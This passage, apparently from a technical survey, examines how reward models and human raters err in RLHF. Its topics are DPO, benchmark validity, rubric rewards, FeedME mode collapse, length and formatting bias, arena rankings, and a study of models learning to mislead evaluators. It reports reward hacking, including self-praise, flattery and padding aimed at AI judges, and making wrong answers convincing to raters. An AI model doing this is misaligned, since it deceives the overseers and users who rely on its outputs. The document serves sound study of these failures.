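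The explanation is that the comparisons leave much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. DPO's training objective depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and one rater prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. The objective then requires only that A and B be equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that nearly always gives C, which nobody has rated. In a small artificial environment, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences outside the data. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's new answers, even if badly, whereas basic DPO does not evaluate them at all.

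Penalising length did not remove the hump either. A model's accuracy at predicting which summary people had preferred had little or no relation to the quality of its own summaries.

### Benchmark accuracy and the policies that result

That last result is a problem for anyone choosing a reward model. They usually rely on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak link between this accuracy and the quality of the trained policy.

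Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for the cause using mathematics problems, where correctness is a matter of fact and rater error is not a factor. They fitted the best-of-n formula to 14 reward models and defined the degree of over-optimisation as the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve. This measure predicted policy quality well. Calculating it takes over 500,000 model runs per reward model, so they tested which benchmark designs that need less computation would correlate with it.

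RewardBench's mathematics pairs set human-written solutions against wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. The human solutions were much shorter, so a reward model could separate the two by length without checking the mathematics. Scores on these pairs explained about 3% of the variation in over-optimisation for one of the two policies tested. Scores from comparing three correct answers with three wrong ones, all drawn from a mix of models, explained 94%. Kim and colleagues advise against tuning a benchmark to match their measure of over-optimisation as closely as possible, because some designs that tracked it very closely predicted the results of PPO less well. That difference may be partly chance, because it is based on only 14 reward models.

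Work since then has mostly confirmed the gap. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a good score on its benchmark is a useful guide for best-of-n, and is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores by writing longer answers, while those trained against a 72-billion-parameter model kept their answers at a stable length. This fits the effect of size in the gold-model experiments, but a larger judge does not guarantee a better policy. *R-Align* (2026) compares two AI judges with similar benchmark scores, one with 14 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion. Reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy trained with the smaller judge kept improving while the one trained with the larger judge collapsed.

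A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training then pushes the policy towards other answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, although some do no harm in training and a few even help. Weighting mistakes by their likely harm usually improved the prediction of policy quality, but the correlation could still be weak, so for now a developer has to train a policy and look at its answers to judge the reward model.

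### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

An ensemble takes the worst case over a handful of trained models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes the worst case over every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy on the starting policy's behaviour. The earlier *Correlated Proxies* uses the same correlation assumption. The new method looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across that set of reward functions.

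The problem has a neat solution. With the proxy score P scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, the training objective becomes

maximise: r · (average P) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (average P)²)

where χ² is a measure of distance from the starting policy that punishes rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. If r is 1, the penalty vanishes and the method trusts the proxy completely. If r is 0.6, the proxy score gets a weight of 0.6 and the penalty a weight of 0.8.

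In five test environments, the method had better worst-case results than the earlier one from *Correlated Proxies*. In principle it also covers rater error, because r describes the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, whatever weakens it. But someone has to choose r, which cannot be determined from ratings alone. The guarantee holds only if the true reward lies in the assumed set and the policy never does anything the starting policy would not do. The correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be for behaviour outside the starting policy's.

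### Rubric rewards

When an AI judge grades against a rubric, it marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Research from 2026 offers little evidence that explicit criteria are harder to game than a learned score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early case in which models fooled the judge by attaching long evaluations of their own work to their answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from a more general finding that AI judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they didn't. The trained model's gains were mostly on criteria that check whether an answer is complete or contains some item.

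Part of the problem is that the judge may mark a criterion as met when it is not. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by grading the same answers with a stronger judge from another model family and counting the criteria that only the training judge accepts. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so this count misses criteria that both wrongly accept. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately plants biases in a judge to study how training comes to exploit them, and lists flattery, self-praise and padding as typical exploits.

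The other part is what the rubric leaves out. Suppose a rubric for a medical answer requires a likely cause, a treatment and advice on when to see a doctor. An answer that contains all three along with a dangerous falsehood gets full marks if no criterion penalises falsehoods. A better judge would give the same score, because the judge is applying the rubric correctly.

The proposed remedies differ accordingly. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This reduces how much the policy can gain by exploiting any one criterion, but it cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins, which could include adding missing criteria.

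## Fine-tuning only on top-rated responses: text-davinci-002

Ensembles and KL penalties are meant to limit the harm that a faulty reward model can do. A developer can also leave the reward model out, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, which it offered to customers in 2022. The model learned only by imitating demonstrations written by people and model answers that raters had marked 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI called this method FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". It returned to PPO and a reward model for the next model, text-davinci-003, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

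FeedME is rejection sampling with human scoring, whereas Meta used a reward model to score answers when it trained its Llama models. In FeedME, the developer discards every answer below the top score, so a nearly perfect answer scored 6 out of 7 has no more effect on training than nonsense scored 1.

Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, told a user that the answers came from a mix of the company's previously trained models, and that probably very few came from models that had only been pretrained.

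### Selection as optimisation

Discarding answers changes what the new model imitates, so this procedure optimises for the raters' approval even though the training step only copies. Let π(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to a prompt, and a(y) the chance that a rater gives y the top mark. The share of answers kept, p, is the average of a(y) over the original model's answers. A new model that imitates the kept answers perfectly has

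π'(y) = π(y) · a(y) / p

An answer with twice the average chance of a top mark becomes twice as common. Since a(y) cannot exceed 1, no answer can become more than 1/p times as common, and that limits the distance the model can move:

KL(π' ‖ π) ≤ ln(1/p)

If raters give one answer in ten the top mark, the limit is ln 10, or about 2.3. The model moves that far only if each answer either always or never gets the top mark, and it moves less if raters are inconsistent.

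The formula also matches the solution to the RLHF objective with ln a(y) as the reward and β = 1. If a developer repeats the procedure, each time sampling from the latest model and asking raters with the same tastes, the probabilities after k rounds are proportional to π(y) · a(y)^k. This is the RLHF solution for β = 1/k, so five rounds of selection have the same target policy as reinforcement learning with β = 0.2.

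### Two rounds in numbers

In an invented example, answers are either correct or wrong and either polished or plain. Raters cannot check every fact, and they like polish.

| Kind of answer | Chance of top mark | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polished | 50% | 20% | 29% | 32% |
| Correct and plain | 30% | 40% | 34% | 23% |
| Wrong and polished | 60% | 20% | 34% | 45% |
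| Wrong and plain | 5% | 20% | 3% | 0.3% |
| **All correct answers** | | 60% | 63% | 54% |
| **Rate of top marks** | | 35% | 45% | 50% |

The rate of top marks rises in both rounds, while correctness rises slightly and then falls below its starting level. (Rounding makes some columns add up imperfectly.)

At the start, correct answers get the top mark 37% of the time and wrong ones 33%, so the top mark is slight evidence that an answer is correct. This is mostly because raters nearly always reject answers that are both wrong and plain, and the first round removes most of those. Among the new model's answers, correct ones get the top mark 39% of the time and wrong ones 56%. The second round therefore favours wrong answers, although the raters' tastes have not changed. A third round would reduce the share of correct answers to 45%, and with enough rounds nearly every answer would be wrong and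 polished.

After two rounds, the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.37, less than best-of-n reaches with four samples. A small divergence does not guarantee that quality has not fallen.

Human-written demonstrations would dilute this effect in FeedME, because raters did not select them using the same rating. The number of rounds of selection used to produce text-davinci-002 is not public. But if some of the earlier models that supplied answers had been trained on highly rated answers, raters' preferences had already shaped the pool before anyone rated it.

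### What a human filter catches

Under FeedME, people select the training examples, so reward-model error doesn't affect this step. The over-optimised summaries of 2020, with their "postponees" and "???", arose because a reward model overrated text that no rater had seen. Under FeedME, a rater would have had to read such a summary and give it 7 out of 7 before it could be used for training.

Rater error still affects this method, because the model learns to imitate a false answer with a top rating just as it would a correct one. Occasional careless ratings mostly make the selection less accurate, but a preference that most raters share shifts the model in the same direction every round.

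As in RLHF, ratings do not filter out habits that raters do not notice or do not mind. If an earlier model had picked up such a habit from a reward model, the new model could learn it from the earlier model's responses.

### Mode collapse and a mistaken diagnosis

Users who knew the original GPT-3 noticed that text-davinci-002's answers varied much less. One of them collected examples in a widely discussed 2022 post and called the effect mode collapse, a term used earlier for image generators that produce only a few of the many outputs they should.

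When the user asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 far more often than any other number. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 often replied that there was no one answer, much like the hedging in InstructGPT. Another user measured this and found such replies about 36% of the time, while around half of the replies plainly said yes. When part of an answer was rewritten and the model continued from there, it often still arrived at the same closing sentence.

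Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities of the next token, which normally makes the text more varied. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense.

The post blamed RLHF, which was understandable because OpenAI's documentation called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, and the InstructGPT paper describes RLHF. Few people had noticed a side note on OpenAI's website saying that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method. The author added a correction after hearing from several people that the model had not gone through RLHF, and new OpenAI documentation in late November 2022 described FeedME.

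Other researchers compared text-davinci-002 with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 and with code-davinci-002, the pretrained model behind both. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few options. The fixation on 97 did not appear in the RLHF model, and across four prompts asking for random numbers, none of the three models consistently had the lowest entropy. They suggested that the KL penalty in RLHF keeps a policy close in variety to its starting model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such constraint.

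Four prompts is a small sample, and the entropy of a single number is a narrow measure. People who used both models for poetry had the opposite impression, finding the RLHF model much harder to steer away from rhymed, cheerful verse. Both observations could be right, because a model can have many options for each next word and still produce the same story every time. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, has described a policy over-optimised for positive sentiment whose stories all ended up at a wedding party.

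### When narrow answers are intended

Developers want some loss of variety. If a model's evidence makes a claim 80% likely, a good assistant says "probably" every time, rather than "yes" to four users and "no" to the fifth.

That defence does not apply to requests for a random number, a joke or a story idea, where many answers are equally good and users benefit from variety. Raters who mark one answer at a time cannot see that the model gives everybody the same joke. If that joke is even slightly better than the alternatives, the model gets the highest marks by giving it every time.

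Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much of the loss of variety comes from models making fewer mistakes. They studied Olmo 3, a family of openly documented models, on tasks with checkable answers, and compared the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones. On MBPP, which consists of short programming problems, 38% of the drop was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from wrong answers disappearing. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about format, 83% was narrowing among correct answers. The defence that models are just making fewer mistakes is therefore about right for some tasks and mostly wrong for others.

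### A taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the lost variety to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar, and that text which is easy to read strikes them as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional answers typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

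where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and π_ref is a pretrained model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is. A positive α means that raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers.

The main test in *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two pretrained models was used to measure typicality. An answer's chance of getting the higher score rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

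This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias. Typical answers may also be clearer or better organised, and matching answers on correctness doesn't control for those qualities. In four other datasets, pretrained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. These results add less evidence because the answers in a pair could also differ in correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4.

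Putting this reward into the solution to the RLHF objective gives

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, the exponent γ shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. If the pretrained model produces two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, the split becomes 69% to 31% with γ at 2, and 98% to 2% with γ at 10. Like the preference for hedging, this is rater error, so a more accurate reward model would not help.

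The same algebra applies to FeedME. If a response's typicality multiplies its chance of a top mark by π_ref(y)^α, each round of selection adds α to the exponent on π_ref(y).

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The HelpSteer test measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token measure corresponds to 0.0057 on the whole-answer measure. With β at 0.02, γ would then be about 1.3, a mild sharpening.

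The theory does not explain every oddity of text-davinci-002, either. Sharpening should make the pretrained model's most likely outputs even more likely, but that model's most common random number was not 97, and its ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to text-davinci-002's. Raising the temperature also failed to restore variety, which suggests that training did more than sharpen the existing probabilities.

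### Selection, imitation and the source of the answers

Imitation alone need not reduce variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the rate for models by the rate for people. If people choose evenly among five options, two of them match 20% of the time. A model whose answers match 40% of the time then has a ratio of 2, as if it had half as many options. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough SFT on real people's answers, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models started more varied than human programmers and others less, and SFT moved both groups towards the human level.

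These models were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters, but the result suggests that SFT, with enough data, reproduces the variety of its training answers. If a FeedME model gives a narrow range of answers, it was probably trained on a narrow range.

Selection can narrow a set of answers even when people wrote all of them. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) compares two ways of training on human-written answers from online forums, one with equal weights and one with weights based on readers' preferences. Preference weighting moved the models away from how people write. The selection formula explains why, since π' equals π only if every answer has the same chance of approval. Some of the loss came from the uneven weighting itself, because randomly shuffling the weights reduced the fit with human answers at least as much.

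The answers can also be narrow before anyone rates them. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 through training. The first version's SFT data came from two AI models, and the variety of its answers fell by 62% during SFT. The second version started from the first's SFT model and trained on data from a broader set of sources. It regained some variety, ending SFT 38% below the pretrained model. DPO then reduced variety by another 4 percentage points in the first version and 23 in the second, so the two finished at similar levels. A third group of models, which skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, kept 93% of the original variety on average.

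Most of the first version's loss came before preference training, so human preferences are not the only cause. They could still have contributed indirectly through the models that wrote the data. text-davinci-002 had both risk factors, since raters filtered its training answers and those answers came largely from one company's models. Without the training data, nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects.

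Results on other models differ. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that a diversity score for the Tulu 3 models' writing fell from 22.5% after pretraining to 5.3% after DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions. It finds no significant difference in how far their style departs from human writing, and places the origin of the recognisable "AI voice" in pretraining. With only four pairs, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is a reason to doubt that raters are responsible for every mannerism.

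Replacing the raters with an AI judge might not remove the preference for typical text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preferences as a judge.

Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work and propose changing the prompt instead. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, rather than for one joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, so much of the variety was still in the model. Asking for several answers may matter more than asking for probabilities. In an independent test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method did about as well as asking for all the answers,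 and sometimes worse.

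## Long and well-formatted answers in reward models and public rankings

Length is the most closely studied surface feature because it is easy to measure. Bullet points are also easy to count, but it is hard to tell from a single answer whether raters favoured it for being typical. Researchers noticed as early as the summarisation work of 2020 that RLHF makes answers longer, but for some years they mostly dismissed this as a quirk of PPO.

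### How much of the gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, readers' upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites determined which answer was preferred. In RLCD, a language model was instructed to write both the better and the worse reply.

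To separate length from other gains, "A Long Way to Go" sorts answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compares the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. Suppose that short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, both before and after training. If training raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90%, the average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but the gain within each bin is zero.

They also ran PPO without a reward model, using 1 − |length/L − 1| as the reward. This is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens, and they set L separately for each dataset.

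| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after ordinary PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain found within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate: PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate: longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%. Stack's answers were already near the length limit, so they could not get much longer.

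A learned reward model thus did about as well as a formula that counts tokens. The win rates come from simulated judges, prompted OpenAI models that may themselves favour length, but such a bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight SFT answers won 48% of the time and averaged 141 tokens. Without the KL penalty, that policy's answers were longer and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The result reflects badly on the reward models, but it doesn't show that the extra words were useless.

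### Which fixes worked

Changes to the PPO step shortened answers on most datasets but never brought them back to the SFT model's length. The best result was on WebGPT, where rescaling the reward cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in win rate. When a length penalty was subtracted from the reward, training failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets.

Changes to the comparison data had larger effects, some good and some bad. The longer answer had won in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and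 reward barely changed.

Another fix added pairs that ranked an answer to the right question above an answer to a different one. These pairs did not target length, but they halved the correlation with length on WebGPT without reducing accuracy on any dataset. Policies trained this way did better than ordinary PPO on Stack, about as well on WebGPT and worse on RLCD, and no fix worked on every dataset.

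To find out why a mild imbalance in the data had become a strong preference for length in the reward model, the team tracked the model's confidence in each pair during training. The model had learned little besides length. Its confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, and when it was confident, it usually favoured the longer response, including in most of the pairs it confidently got wrong.

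### Confident wording

Qualities other than length can also stand in for substance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid raters score answers for overall quality and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, and much more than factual errors did.

The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. They checked 300 answers themselves, roughly 60 for each kind of instruction. These figures exclude refusals.

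| Requested tone | Factual errors according to raters | Factual errors according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters' count fell as the researchers' count rose. The raters had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so poor instructions alone do not explain the difference. The exact rates are rough because there were so few answers per tone, and the researchers did not claim that their own labels were unbiased. Still, the gap is large and is a clear case of rater error.

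Perceived assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores, at 0.68. That correlation alone is ambiguous, since good answers may simply sound more assured.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both answers in a pair were therefore rewrites by the same model, so any quirks it introduced should largely cancel out.

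The researchers collected 100 pairs of responses for each feature, had three people vote on each pair, and computed skew and miscalibration. Skew is how often a judge prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often a model disagrees with the human majority. A reward model could match people's skew and still judge individual pairs badly. If people and the model each preferred the version with a list in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skews would be equal and miscalibration would be 100%.

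Across four reward models trained on the same open collection of comparisons, miscalibration averaged 39.4%. Some of that is noise in the human votes, because three people are a small jury. The features differed a great deal:

- For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, and favoured the feature much more often than people did.
- For lists, they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models liked lists very much, but so did the people.
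- For length, the disagreement was substantial, though smaller than for jargon.

The training data partly explains these biases. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, the formatted answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, so the models had turned a slight tendency into a strong one, much as Singhal and colleagues found with length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues proposed reducing this miscalibration by adding counterfactual examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon or a list, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose to 17.3% for lists and rose slightly for agreement with the user.

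Those increases follow from the method. The answer with the feature loses in every added pair, so the reward model learns to score the feature lower in general, whether or not people dislike it. This corrects an error for jargon but creates one for lists, where the models already matched people. A developer therefore needs human votes on such pairs before deciding which features to penalise. The corrected models scored about the same on RewardBench as before, but this is only mildly reassuring because RewardBench scores are weakly linked to policy quality.

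### Chatbot Arena and style control

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, collects the same kind of judgement from the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores. Companies advertise a high rank, so the votes influence development even when nobody trains on them.

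In 2024 the small model GPT-4o mini surprised many users by ranking alongside much larger models on ChatBotArena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks and that Claude refused too many requests.

The site's operators responded with style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds terms for style to the regression:

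log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, z is the difference between the two token counts divided by their sum, then rescaled. Before rescaling, answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The regression uses all the votes to estimate each γ and the model scores together.

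Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the three formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are typically one unit longer on the rescaled measure. Length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41, and the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
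|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Formatting mattered more for some models than its small coefficients suggest. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th (statistically tied models share a rank). Longer answers usually contain more formatting, so when the regression includes both, it attributes most of their combined effect to length.

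LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. None of these versions adjusts for refusals, the other reason Interconnects gave for GPT-4o mini's success.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and a version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on the arena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the arena. Meta had submitted a different model to the arena, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it described as optimised for conversation.

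LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the answers from Meta's experimental Llama 4 model were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena criticised Meta for not making clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". But Meta had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions. Neowin reported that LMArena ranked the unmodified model below rivals that were months old.

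The episode is unusually good evidence of how much tuning for voters can raise a model's rank, since the two models were closely related. But Meta has not published what it changed, so style may not explain the whole difference in rank.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and the arena's rules

Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the arena of favouring a few large companies. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team counted 27 unreleased Meta models being tested in the month before the Llama 4 launch. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score is a form of best-of-n selection applied to whole models.

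To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Both scores had margins of about 21 points, so the difference was luck, but a company allowed to choose would keep the lucky score. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would come out about 20 points too high on average. Two versions of a larger model that really did differ scored 1,059 and 1,097. (The paper's simulated gains are less useful, because its summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants and its main text about 50 points for 20.)

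Large companies also received more of the arena's data, and Singh and colleagues tested how supervised fine-tuning on that data affected a model's scores. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the arena. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult arena prompts, the win rate against a fixed comparison model rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

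They interpret this as overfitting to the arena. That is possible, but a multiple-choice test would also miss a real improvement in answering open questions. GPT-4o judged the ArenaHard answers, and *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the claims. It said that the bias from choosing among variants "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised to state openly that any company may test several variants, and to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten models at once.

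Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, so the scores of the identical copies would converge again. But a variant that scores well because voters like its emoji will keep scoring well.

Arena has tightened its rules on the problem that Maverick exposed. Under the version last updated on 30 April 2026, a company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena also removes models that are not public within two weeks of the score's release, and companies must give it access for at least 30 days. A company could still list an emoji-filled version, as long as it released that same version to the public.

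### Whether readers want long answers

Reward models' preference for long, structured answers may be less of a problem than it seems, since readers may want detail and lists are easy to scan. If so, these models are correctly rewarding qualities that readers value, and style control removes part of what makes an answer good.

A regression on votes, such as LMSYS's style control, cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for the better content that can come with it. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where a worked explanation makes the answer both longer and better. Style control would wrongly remove some of the credit for that explanation. Sorting answers by length has the same limit, since it can show that PPO increased reward by making answers longer but not whether readers benefited.

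Paired rewrites with human votes can better show whether a reward model has exaggerated people's preference or reproduced it, provided that the rewriting leaves the content alone. On this test, reward models' higher scores for lists seem to reflect what people choose, while their higher scores for vagueness and jargon look like errors. But the test covers only one step from an ordinary answer to a more formatted one, and people's preferences can have a limit that reward models miss. Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues gave longer answers higher scores only until the answers became repetitive.

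Even when a reward model or ranking accurately reflects people's choices, those choices may rest on a shortcut, and checking for one requires a standard independent of the ratings. Hosking and colleagues did their own fact-checking. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in the answers, so they knew which ones were flawed before anyone rated them. If raters prefer the longer or more assured version just as often when it contains a planted error, they are not rewarding it for being informative.

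Neither method shows whether a correct list serves a reader better than a correct paragraph. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning readers to one version or the other, with identical facts, and measuring how quickly and accurately they use it. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. If readers of the list did no better but still preferred it, a developer would have to decide whether their preference alone was a reason to use lists. Following the preference seems reasonable for formatting, where a wrong choice does little harm, but it is much harder to defend for an assertive tone that makes errors less noticeable.

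## Wrong answers that convince evaluators: a disputed experiment

Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer assertively, and raters missed more of the errors in those answers. Training on human approval might have the same effect without any such instruction, by teaching a model to make its mistakes harder to spot. Human ratings exposed the over-optimised summaries of 2020, but they would not expose an error that the raters and the reward model both miss.

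Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, report experiments in which models trained with RLHF learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were correct. A later critique argues that faults in the training code caused much of the effect.

### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues used tasks on which correctness doesn't depend on the evaluators' opinion. QuALITY is a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. For each question they kept two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, as determined by people who had no time limit. The model picked an option and argued for it. APPS is a set of programming problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's unit tests, 34 on average.

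They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on demonstrations, one for each task, and then ran PPO with three different rewards:

- For question answering, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions.
- A general reward model, also for question answering, learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest unit tests. In a pilot study, human evaluators had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, and this reward was meant to imitate them.

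The programming reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators matched one another, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 respectively. The correlation between true correctness and the verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

Thirty-five freelancers, all experienced readers, then judged the answers to the reading questions. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct verdicts. The team sampled 250 questions for each task and calculated four measures:

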